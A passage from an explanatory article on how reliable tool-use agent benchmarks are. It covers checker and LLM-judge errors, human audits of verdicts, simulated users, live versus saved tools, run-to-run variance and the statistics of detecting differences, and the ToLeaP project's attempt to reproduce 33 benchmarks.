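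Zhu and colleagues exploited the method with a second artificial agent, which outputs all the data it can reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, which is one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the agent that did nothing. Short required strings are also a weakness, because a string like "4" will appear by accident in many replies.

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer in any wording, but it can also accept a wrong one that looks right. In one task from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. The judge also accepted empty replies to questions whose correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that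 faults in WebArena's string matching and judging raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

The judge in MCP-Atlas reads only the final answer, so a lucky guess can pass. Judges also fail correct answers when their criteria require something the user never asked for.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a benchmark that simulates 35 services such as Gmail and Stripe. Code checks fixed properties of the final state, such as whether the agent sent exactly one reply. An LLM judge compares the agent's changes to the database with a reference solution and may accept valid alternatives. Other judges read the final message and check whether the agent followed its instructions. Each judge normally decides by a majority of three votes, and an attempt must pass every applicable check.

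They then had people review the judges' verdicts on 200 records. The reviewers agreed with 97.5% of the verdicts on database changes, 92% on final messages and 100% on instructions. LLM judges can evidently be quite accurate when they have a reference solution and narrow criteria. The code made mistakes too, wrongly rejecting an estimated 2.1% of attempts before Yang and colleagues corrected it. That estimate comes from cases where the code and a judge disagreed, so it leaves out any attempt that both wrongly rejected. Requiring every check to pass also makes a correct attempt more likely to fail, because one false rejection is enough to fail it.

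### One wrong call out of four

A task with several calls raises a further question, which is how much one mistake should cost. *UniToolCall*, by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines strict and flexible measures for this. For a single task they are:

strict precision = 1 if the number of calls and every function name are right, otherwise 0

flexible precision = calls with the right name / all calls

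strict parameter accuracy = calls with the right name and exactly the right arguments / all calls

A missing call counts as a wrong one, so a model can't raise its score by attempting less.

Suppose a user planning a trip needs four calls: search for flights, search for a hotel in Denver for two nights, get the weather and convert some money. The model gets every call right except the hotel search. The table shows the scores for two different mistakes in that search. Its last column applies the strictest possible rule, which requires every name and every argument to be right.

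| Mistake | Strict precision | Flexible precision | Strict parameter accuracy | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for three nights | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Calls a restaurant search instead | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

The same output can score anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the measure. The names of the measures don't help much, since strict precision ignores the arguments and strict parameter accuracy gives partial credit. *UniToolCall*'s main result is that a small fine-tuned model reached a strict precision of 93.0% on single-turn tasks, ahead of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That score measures only the choice of tools.

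A fourth measure, flexible parameter accuracy, also accepts arguments that are similar enough to the ground truth, using a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. For example, "city Denver nights 3" and "city Denver nights 2" share three of four words, so their similarity is 0.75 and the wrong booking counts as correct. This tolerance suits search phrases much better than numbers or dates.

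All-or-nothing scoring can also separate models that get the same score with partial credit. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks of four calls and get 36 of the 40 calls right. One makes all four mistakes in a single task, and the other makes one mistake in each of four tasks. Both get 90% with partial credit, but if a task must be entirely right, the first gets 90% and the second 60%. The all-or-nothing score is more informative for a user who wants a whole trip arranged, while partial credit is more informative for a developer looking for the faulty call.

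### An audit of 496 verdicts

Vaghasiya and colleagues measured how often the official verdict is wrong in four benchmarks. They ran one model on each and kept complete records with their own software, Harness Lab. Three expert reviewers read the requests, calls, results, state changes and final replies, then judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, settling disagreements through adjudication.

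| Benchmark | Checker | Model | Tasks | Disagreements with experts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and statements about the conversation | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, claims in the answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax-tree matching and state check | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge, whole record | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
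| All four | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Neither kind of checker is clearly better. LLM judges have both the highest and the second-lowest error rates in the table. The BFCL row combines two methods, so it gives no separate error rate for syntax-tree matching.

A checker's error rate can be larger than the resulting error in the official score, because false failures and false passes offset each other. Of the 11 errors on τ²-Bench, eight were false failures and three were false passes, so the official count of successes was five tasks too low, or about 4.5 points. The paper gives no such breakdown for the other benchmarks, so their scores could be off by anything up to the full error rate.

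In one false failure, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made all five expected calls, and the final database was correct. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported a total of $708. The checker marked the run as a failure because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer was cancelling.

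The paper lists this case under retail, but the example seems misplaced, since flight reservations belong to the airline domain. One of the two cancelled reservations, XEHM4B, also appears in an airline task on Cuadron and colleagues' list. The retail row itself probably describes retail, since it has 112 tasks and the original airline set has only 50.

Cuadron and colleagues objected to the task with that reservation for a different reason. They read the policy as requiring the agent to upgrade the booking to business class before cancelling it, but the ground truth had economy. Vaghasiya and colleagues treated the matching database as correct. If both teams were looking at the same ground truth, an attempt that one team defends as a success contains a mistake according to the other.

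In the audit's main example of a false pass, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without processing either return. The agent passed because the expected final database was the same as the starting one and no other criterion required a return. The reviewers called this a failure, although a transfer is sometimes the right response. In another retail task, Cuadron and colleagues removed a return from the ground truth because the agent should not have taken an irreversible step just before transferring the customer to a human.

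### How far to trust the audit

Such cases suggest that some of the 92 disagreements are open to argument. The paper does not report how often the three reviewers disagreed with one another, which would show how many of the 92 are debatable. The reviewers spent 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per task. If all three read every record, each spent less than four minutes per record on average.

The samples are also small. If the tasks count as random samples, the margin of error is about 5 to 9 points, so the difference between 9.8% and 13.5% could be chance, but the difference between 9.8% and 30.5% is too large for that. The highest figure comes from a setup in which the scoring software used a language model to write new criteria for each task in every run, and used the human-written steps only if that failed. The software's default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's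 paper recommends. The audit shows that LiveMCPBench can be very unreliable in a setup people may actually use, but a stronger judge with fixed criteria might do better.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer an alternative benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which uses ordinary code to check facts such as "the file exists" or "the calendar contains the event" after each turn. A task can't pass if a required check fails. An LLM judge assesses only qualities such as communication, and its assessment can't override the code's results. If a call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to repair it, and the benchmark separately records successes that follow a repair.

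Vaghasiya and colleagues tested six models on 70 tasks, and the checker's verdicts agreed with expert judgment in 401 of 420 cases, or 95.5%. All 19 errors were successful attempts that the checker marked as failed. Agreement was higher than the 81.5% across the audited benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different, and Vaghasiya and colleagues say that it is not a controlled comparison. The tasks were also fairly easy. The experts judged 365 of the 420 attempts successful, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. It is more impressive that the checker passed none of the 55 failed attempts.

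### Whether wrong verdicts change a ranking

With only one model per benchmark, the audit can't show whether checker errors put models in the wrong order. A short formula shows when they would. Let s be the share of tasks a model really completes, f the share of those successes that the checker fails, and g the share of the model's failures that it passes. Then:

official score = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

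If a checker wrongly fails 10% of every model's successes and wrongly passes 10% of its failures, true scores of 80% and 70% become 74% and 66%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. Now suppose the checker passes no failures but wrongly fails 15% of the better model's successes, perhaps because of how that model words its answers, and none of the other model's. The scores become 68% and 70%, and the weaker model leads.

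In practice, checkers make more errors on some models than on others. Even with Tool-Veritas, the checker made no mistakes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six on GPT-4o-mini. Experts counted 66 successes each for Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, but the benchmark scored MiniMax-M3 four tasks lower. These numbers are small, but the effect is larger on τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original tasks and on their revised version. The table shows the averages of three runs without their safeguard.

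| Model | Airline, original | Airline, revised | Retail, original | Retail, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 gains 33.6 points and moves from last place to first, while Qwen3 gains only 9.2. On retail, Claude overtakes GPT-5 by less than a point. The table shows the combined effect of better ground truth and clearer tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote unclear requests after finding that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. For example, one customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one of them.

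A small average error can reorder a crowded leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, in which inadequate tests inflated scores by only about 2%, yet 24% of the top 50 positions were wrong.

### Corrections to τ-bench

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is used to check whether only an agent with the ability being tested can solve a task, whether a positive verdict really means success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults on the first point, seven on the second and all ten on the third. One of the checklist's recommendations, publishing the score of an agent that does nothing, takes almost no effort.

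τ-bench's maintainers have accepted much of the criticism. In its announcement of τ³-Bench, Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, describes fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks that correct expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the criteria. Sierra credits an Amazon project called τ²-Bench Verified in particular, as well as changes that Anthropic and others proposed. The announcement does not address Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit.

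Princeton's agent leaderboard, HAL, offers a version of the benchmark that leaves out faulty tasks instead of correcting them. According to its page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* omits those 24. This avoids arguments about the right correction, but with only 26 tasks left, each one counts for 3.8 points instead of 2. A τ-bench airline score may now come from the original tasks, Amazon's revision, Sierra's revision or Princeton's subset, and scores are comparable only within the same version.

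## What changes between two runs of the same test

A benchmark score can change even if nobody edits the tasks, the harness or the checker. Some benchmarks call live services, which their owners update or shut down. Others use a language model to play the customer, and its behaviour varies between conversations. The model being tested may also, by chance, solve a task in one run and fail it in another. Repeating a test helps only with chance, and can't restore a service that has closed.

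### Live tools that disappear

*StableToolBench* retested ToolBench's web interfaces in early 2024 and found that fewer than half still worked. Most of the failed calls were to unavailable interfaces, and some failed because the caller lacked authorisation. *StableToolBench* also repeated four of ToolBench's experiments with the original settings and got lower pass rates in all four.

To see how much missing tools matter, the team switched off 10%, 20% and then 50% of a set of working tools, and pass rates fell considerably. The judge was also unstable. ToolBench counted a task as passed whenever its judge, a version of GPT-3.5, labeled it unsolvable. The team ran another version of GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks three times with chain of thought, which follows a single line of reasoning, and three times with depth-first search, which can go back and try another call after a failure.

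| | Chain of thought, three runs | Depth-first search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 33.0%, 31.5%, 37.5% | 50.5%, 46.5%, 55.0% |
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 23, 29, 40 | 68, 59, 54 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 19, 16, 20 | 17, 20, 22 |

Depth-first search leads by almost 17 points on average, yet the judge accepted nearly the same number of answers from both methods (55 and 59 out of 600). Most of the lead comes from tasks that the judge labeled unsolvable. It used that label about twice as often for depth-first search, even though the tasks were identical.

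*StableToolBench* replaces the judge with GPT-4 Turbo and sends tool calls to a virtual server. It keeps only the 765 of 1,100 tasks that a group of three language models classified as solvable. The server first checks a cache for a stored response to exactly the same call. If there is none, it tries the real interface, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a response from the tool's documentation and up to five real examples. The server then stores the new response. With this setup, switching off half of the tools made no significant difference to the pass rates.

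The cache works best for models that have already used it. It answered about 97% of calls from the four combinations of model and method whose earlier runs helped fill it, but between 76% and 91% of calls from newer models. A slightly earlier version of the cache, with 91.6% of the final entries, answered only about 35% of calls from either group. The last entries made most of the difference, probably because they came from recent runs of the same models. A model released later would probably get more of its responses from the simulator. Evaluators who let the cache grow between runs also change the environment.

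The simulator and the judge are commercial models that change. GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate with depth-first search varied from 73.2% to 77.3% depending on the simulator's version and temperature. In the paper's main results, scored in May 2024 by a newer version of the judge, the same model and search method got 60.6% and fell behind an older GPT-3.5 model that they had previously beaten. The paper doesn't isolate the cause, but the change of judge is the most obvious explanation.

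A simulated response also only has to be plausible. The team's example is a weather service, which needs to return a reasonable temperature, not necessarily the real one. Three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 interfaces and could not reliably tell them apart. Even so, simulated tools may not give the same scores as real ones. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested three models with both. Many of the interfaces needed for the old tasks no longer existed, so they wrote new tasks and kept 158 for which every tool worked. Scores were much lower when GPT-4o simulated the tools than when the tools were real. When the tools were simulated by a small model they had trained to imitate more than 7,000 real interfaces, scores were close to those with real tools.

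A more stable environment can also remove a difficulty that some methods handle better than others. With the original virtual server, depth-first search raised the average pass rate of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for ToolBench, from 33.9% to 46.6%. With a version of the trained simulator, the two methods scored 22.8% and 22.9%. Guo and colleagues think the advantage of depth-first search shrank because fewer tools failed, so there was less need to try again. The judge had also changed, so this may not be the whole explanation. But real tools fail, and a benchmark in which they never do can't measure how well an agent recovers.

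### Live web pages and saved copies

Newer benchmarks often connect to their tools through MCP, the common standard described earlier, which Mo and colleagues present as a stable alternative to collections of web interfaces. A standard can keep the format of a call stable, but the tool may still return different results. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about BFCL version 4, where every model has the same search and page-reading tools but may get different pages.

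Zhu, Li and colleagues measured the difference with UniACE, their framework for running several benchmarks through one harness. They used BFCL's web-search questions and the research tasks from MultiAgentBench, which tests cooperation between agents. They ran both first on the live web and then on saved copies of web pages.

| Test | Model | Live web | Saved pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
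| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | +34.5 points |
| BFCL web search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | +7.5 points |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | +7.0 points |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | +37.7 points |

All four scores are higher with saved pages, but by very different amounts. On BFCL, Gemini's lead over Qwen shrinks from 46.5 points to 19.5. On MultiAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama grows from 4.3 points to 35. From the live results alone, GPT-4o-mini and Llama would look nearly equal at research.

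Several kinds of failure recorded in the live runs had little to do with the model's ability. Some reference pages had disappeared after their sites changed. Other sites blocked automated visitors and returned empty or garbled text. The retrieval tools also returned advertisements and menus, which used up space in the model's context window. Qwen averaged 4.3 steps in both settings, but read 126,900 tokens per task on the live web and only 16,900 with saved pages. Reading less can't explain GPT-4o-mini's gain, since that model read slightly more text with saved pages than on the live web.

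The saved pages also make the task easier because an agent searches a small, clean collection that should contain the answer. Zhu, Li and colleagues collected the pages from the benchmarks' official reference sources and checked them by hand. They warn against attributing the differences to the web's instability alone. Saved pages are better for comparing models, because every model can reach the same evidence, but they are a weaker test of whether an agent can find information on today's web.

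Readers also need to know which setting a published score comes from. UniACE's main comparison places Qwen's 59.0%, measured on saved pages, beside the 22.5% from BFCL's original harness, a difference of 36.5 points. Qwen scored 24.5% in UniACE on the live web, so its score rose only 2 points when the harness changed and the other 34.5 when saved pages replaced the live ones.

For live tests, the date matters as much as the settings. If a laboratory tests a new model in December and compares it with an older model's score from March, it can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from changes in the web. To find out, it would have to run the older model again in December.

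### Simulated users

τ-bench avoids outside services by using its own database, but its customer is a language model. The simulator receives written instructions about who the customer is, what they want and what they know, and it has to reveal this information naturally in conversation. It can get this wrong in either direction. A simulated customer who invents a booking number may make a task impossible, while one who volunteers information too early may do part of the agent's work.

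Barres and colleagues checked conversations from their τ²-Bench for errors by the simulated customer and separately counted the critical ones, which could affect whether the task succeeds. Error rates were high in both the retail and airline tasks, which use the simulator inherited from τ-bench. In the new telecom tasks, when the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check its mock phone instead of relying on its memory of a long instruction. The customer's tools return only what a person could read on the screen, and the customer uses them only when the agent asks.

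Yang and colleagues limited the simulated user further in MultiVerse. Each conversation task has one or more hidden facts, such as the new time for a family dinner. The simulated user, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash, answers direct questions about those facts and declines most other questions. It may also correct a wrong value the agent states. Human reviewers checked 100 conversations against these rules.

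Two other studies reviewed simulated users in the τ-bench family. *AURA* (2025) examined 50 airline conversations in which GPT-4o played the customer. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which adds tasks that require searching documents, had two people with customer service experience label 194 conversations.

| Tasks | Reviewed by | Conversations with any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | Barres and colleagues | 40% | 12% |
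| τ-bench airline | Barres and colleagues | 47% | 13% |
| τ-bench airline | *AURA* | 22% | not reported |
| τ²-Bench telecom | Barres and colleagues | 16% | 6% |
| τ-Knowledge | *τ-Knowledge* | not reported | 2% |
| MultiVerse | Yang and colleagues | 3% | not reported |

The two airline rows show that error rates also depend on who counts the errors and how strictly. But the improvement from 40–47% to 16% is large, and the same team measured both. MultiVerse's 3% comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be as high as about 8%. Its simulator also has a much easier task because it only answers questions, so it can't test how an agent handles a customer who changes their mind or argues about the policy.

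Critical errors by the simulated customer limit the score of even a perfect agent. Suppose an agent would solve 80% of tasks with a customer who made no mistakes, and every critical error causes a failure. The agent would score about 70% if critical errors occurred in 12% of conversations, and about 75% if they occurred in 6%. Replacing the simulator could therefore raise the score by about 5 points without any change to the agent. The real effect is probably smaller, because a critical error does not always cause a failure.

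Simulator errors can also raise scores. *ARGUS* (2026) compared several language models as simulated users. Weaker models made more mistakes, but many of the flawed conversations still ended in the correct final state. The false-positive rate was highest with Qwen3-32B, at 64.7%. In some of these conversations, the simulated user took a shortcut that helped the agent reach the right result without the exchange the task was supposed to test. Because a weak simulator can make some tasks impossible and others too easy, a higher score with a new simulator doesn't show that the new simulator is better. The simulator is part of the test environment, so reports should give the name and version of the model that played the user alongside the score.

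These errors do not necessarily change a ranking. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of agents that speak on the phone, removed 305 calls in which the simulated caller skipped a request, supplied a figure it should have asked for or hung up while waiting. It also removed 60 wrong verdicts and 37 lost sessions. Removing all of these raised the share of completed calls only from 27.2% to 29.1% and left the top five systems in the same order. The review looked mainly at suspected errors, so others may remain.

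### How much a score varies by chance

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on LiveMCPBench 23 times, and it passed between 55 and 73 of the 95 tasks. The mean pass rate was 69.4%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the mean) of 5.4 percentage points.

Part of this variation comes from the judge. The scoring software writes a new list of criteria in every run, so the same attempt could pass in one run and fail in another because the second list is stricter. The judge can also give different verdicts with the same list.

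It is possible to work out how much variation to expect if each task succeeds or fails independently. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model passes task i in a given run. Then:

standard deviation of the score = √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N

A task that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum, and a task with a 50% chance adds the most. For a given mean, the result is largest when every task has the same probability. With a mean of 69.4% and 95 tasks, the maximum is:

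√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The standard deviation is much smaller with a more realistic mixture of tasks. If the model always passed 57 of the tasks, always failed 19 and had an even chance on each of the other 19, the mean score would be 70% and the standard deviation only 2.3 points.

The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is above even the maximum. This is weak evidence that something, such as a slow server or a request limit, affected many tasks in the same run. The evidence is weak because a standard deviation estimated from 23 runs is itself uncertain. If the true value were 4.7, about 15% of such experiments would produce 5.4 or more.

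The result implies either that the outcome of most tasks was quite unpredictable or that the tasks were not independent. The judge's changing criteria could add to the unpredictability, because a task the agent would otherwise always pass or always fail could then be scored either way. But if the software writes each task's criteria independently, these changes can't push the standard deviation above 4.7. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't separate variation in the agent from variation in the judge. To do so, they would need to save one set of attempts and score it repeatedly.

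Whatever causes the variation, leaderboard readers can expect two single runs of the same model to differ by 15 points or more about one time in twenty, given a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The full range of 18.9 points is not unusual for 23 results, because the highest and lowest are normally almost four standard deviations apart.

Scores vary less on a larger benchmark with a fixed checker. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, where ordinary tests decide whether a repair works. It ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of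 1.0 point, about half the maximum for independent tasks at that mean. This is expected if the model almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make repeated runs identical. The model should then always choose the most probable next token, but serving software groups requests and splits calculations in ways that cause tiny numerical differences, which can change which token is most probable. Once one token differs, later tokens are predicted from different text. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in only one file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Temperature 0 can also lower scores. With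 one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview's mean score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure consistency, which matters if customers will depend on an agent. If a model passes task i in cᵢ of m runs, and C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a, then:

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

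The metric pass@k estimates how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates how often all k do. τ-bench introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent that handles a refund correctly only some of the time is of limited use. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time, so five attempts would give mixed results on 37.4% of tasks.

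### How large a difference a test can detect

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs are needed to tell two models apart. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs for each model is then approximately:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

When scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their study, it takes 9 runs per model to detect a difference of 2 points between two models. Detecting 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. If both models' scores varied as much as those of the model on LiveMCPBench, it would take about 5 runs per model to detect a difference of 10 points, 19 to detect 5 and 115 to detect 2.

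Evaluators can learn more from each run by comparing results task by task. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 45 tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help show which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally good, A and B are equally likely to be the one that passed each of these tasks. Under that assumption, McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

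Suppose the models disagree on six tasks and A wins all six. The probability that either model would win all six by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If A wins five and B wins one, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 22%, so the difference is not significant. With fewer than six disagreements, no result can be significant.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that variation between runs limits what small benchmarks can detect. They ran programming agents on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and two runs typically disagreed on about six tasks, whether the researchers had changed the harness or kept everything the same. At that rate, a 45-task test detects a difference of 12.9 points only about half the time. With the 445 other tasks they could score, it detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

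Comparing two models task by task makes the estimated difference between them more precise, because both are tested on the same easy and hard tasks. Suppose two models score around 80% on 445 tasks and disagree on 14% of them. Treating their scores as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the difference, and the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 7.5 points. A paired comparison reduces these to 1.8 and 5 points. But it requires results for each task, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

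The 5-point figure is also too low for comparing models, because different models disagree more often than two runs of one model. On the 45 hard tasks, the median disagreement was 26% between different models and 13% between unchanged reruns of the same model. If two models disagreed on 26% of the 445 tasks, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be nearly 7 points. Many tool-calling tests have far fewer than 445 tasks. τ-bench has only 50 airline tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that if two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, a test with fewer than 55 tasks would detect even the largest possible difference less than four times in five.

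Two runs can also have similar totals even when many individual results differ. If three tasks go from pass to fail and three others go from fail to pass, the score stays the same although six results have changed. A developer who studies individual failures after a single run may therefore be trying to fix problems that would not appear in the next run.

A paired test on a single run can still mislead. When Liu and Han compared three harnesses with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the scores were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, one harness was 3.4 points behind another, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. When they had several runs, they averaged each task's results across runs before comparing harnesses task by task, which keeps the advantage of pairing and reduces the effect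 of one lucky or unlucky run.

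## Reproducing 33 benchmarks: the ToLeaP project

Repeated runs show how much a score varies within one laboratory, but not whether another team using the published code would get the published score. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to find out for 33 tool-use benchmarks in *ToLeaP* (Tool Learning Platform). The project also aimed to offer one-click evaluation, in which a user names a model and gets its scores on several benchmarks. The team, led from Tsinghua University, tested 41 models.

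The "33 benchmarks" in the abstract are those the team tried to reproduce, according to the appendix. Seven of the benchmarks ended up in the platform, and most of the other attempts failed.

### Why most of the benchmarks would not run

Chen and colleagues sort the benchmarks into three tiers. Integrated benchmarks run inside ToLeaP and give results consistent with the original papers. Benchmarks in the middle tier can reproduce the original results with their own code but do not fit into the platform. Those in the last tier lack essential code or data.

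Benchmarks in the middle tier can be harder to reproduce than its definition suggests. The paper reports no scores for ToolBench, the tier's main example. ToolBench's code is outdated, and its connections to outside services failed. The team tried simulating the tools with GPT-4o, but the code supports only commercial models and ToolLLaMA, the model trained for the benchmark. ToolLLaMA took more than ten minutes per output and over an hour for an average query. At that speed, the 1,100 test tasks would take about 46 days if run one after another.

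A list at the end of *ToLeaP* (2025) gives the reason for each of the 25 benchmarks that the team left out:

| Benchmark | What stopped the team |
|---|---|
| APIBench, UltraTool | No evaluation program |
| RestBench, MetaTool | No evaluation code or correct answers, and no useful reply from the developers |
| API-BLEND | Only scripts for converting data |
| ToolSword | Data but no code |
| SciToolBench | Essential code or data missing |
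| WTU-Eval | No code repository |
| SoAyBench | Missing files and serious errors in the code |
| NexusRaven | Dead links |
| ToolBench1, ToolBench2 | Outdated interfaces to outside services |
| ToolAlpaca | Some parameters for real services missing or unclear |
| ToolTalk, GeoLLM-QA | Connection errors |
| ToolQA | Scattered data, complex tools and unmaintained code |
| ShortcutsBench | Needs Apple's system and an Apple account, and a firewall blocked access |
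| ToolEyes | Software conflicts, and changes in commercial models |
| ToolEmu, ToolSandbox, StableToolBench | Conflicts between software versions |
| VIoT | An unresolved error in a software library |
| MLLM-Tool, GTA | Tasks involve media other than text |
| ToolLens | Uses ToolBench's data and is not a separate benchmark |

Missing or broken material from the developers accounts for ten of the 25. In most of these cases, publishing the code and the correct answers would have let others try. Another seven depend mainly on outside services, unusual equipment or hard-to-assemble data, which take continuing work to maintain.

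Software conflicts differ from other failures because they depend partly on how ToLeaP works. ToolSandbox, for example, needed software versions that conflicted with those of other benchmarks. It could not easily share an installation with them, but it might still run on a separate machine. StableToolBench keeps its environment stable by replacing ToolBench's dead services with simulated ones, but it still failed because inference was slow and its code had become outdated as other software changed.

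The paper is inconsistent about how many benchmarks it integrates. The abstract gives seven. The definition of the top tier mentions six, plus two that the team added after reviewers' suggestions, for a total of eight. The final list is numbered 1 to 7 but has only six names: TaskBench, T-Eval, SealTools, RoTBench, InjecAgent and BFCL. The paper has detailed scores for these six and for API-Bank, so seven is the best-supported number.

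API-Bank is the weakest of the seven. Its original code could evaluate only commercial models, so the team added support for open ones. A conflict with a translation package prevented some tasks from running, and the team acknowledges that this caused deviations in the scores. The results also look odd, with Qwen2-1.5B, one of the smallest models in the study, coming first at 45.3%, ahead of GPT-4o at 40.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 29.3%.

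### From a model's name to a score

The seven benchmarks test different things and originally used different formats:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| RoTBench | Choosing a tool and filling in its parameters, in a clean version and four noisy ones |
| SealTools | Valid output, choice of tools and parameters |
| TaskBench | Breaking a request into steps and connecting the right tools |
| BFCL | Single-turn and multi-turn function calls |
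| T-Eval | Planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding, following instructions and review |
| InjecAgent | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output |
| API-Bank | Calls with a given tool description, and calls that first require a search for the tool |

ToLeaP first converts each benchmark's input into a common form, then runs the model in one of two ways. The chat method arranges the input as a conversation and usually runs on vLLM. The streaming method gives the model plain text to continue and runs on Hugging Face's transformers library. Chen and colleagues found that streaming worked better for the Llama-2 models and chat for Llama 3.1 and newer ones.

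For each model, the team kept whichever method gave the higher score. This sensibly avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable input format, but it also means that the models did not all run under the same conditions, and it raises scores slightly. If both methods suit a model equally well and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the higher one will be about 0.8 points too high on average.

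All models ran at temperature 0, with a maximum input of 4,096 tokens. This limit is a concern for multi-turn tasks, where the conversation grows with each call and result. The paper does not explain what happens to longer inputs, so the effect is hard to judge. Watt-tool-70B, a model trained for tool calling, scored 55.5% on BFCL's long-context tasks, so the limit may not have applied the same way in every benchmark.

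Finally, ToLeaP calculates the scores each benchmark defines, 64 in all by the paper's count. It also combines them into an average weighted by sample size.

### Faults in the benchmarks

While getting the benchmarks to run, the team found settings that lowered scores for reasons unrelated to tool use. T-Eval's template for Llama-2 models mistakenly used a backslash instead of a forward slash in the marker that closes the user's message, so the models received a format they had not seen in training.

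SealTools limited replies to 256 tokens, which cut many of them off. TaskBench requires a complicated JSON structure, and its parser often failed to read the models' replies. Requiring that structure is legitimate if the user's software needs it, but a reply that can't be parsed doesn't show that the model chose the wrong tool.

These faults create a conflict between reproducing a score and correcting it. Suppose a model scored 60% on SealTools with the short limit and would score 70% with a longer one. A team can reproduce the published 60% by keeping the short limit, but that score is too low. Using the longer limit would give a better measurement, but the result would look like a failed reproduction. Chen and colleagues write that their revised benchmarks agree with the original papers, but they publish no scores from before and after the revisions, so the size of each fault's effect is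 unknown.

The team also examined more than 3,000 failed attempts and attributes at least 10% of them to wrong information in the benchmarks. This is a share of the failures, so its effect on a score depends on how often the model fails:
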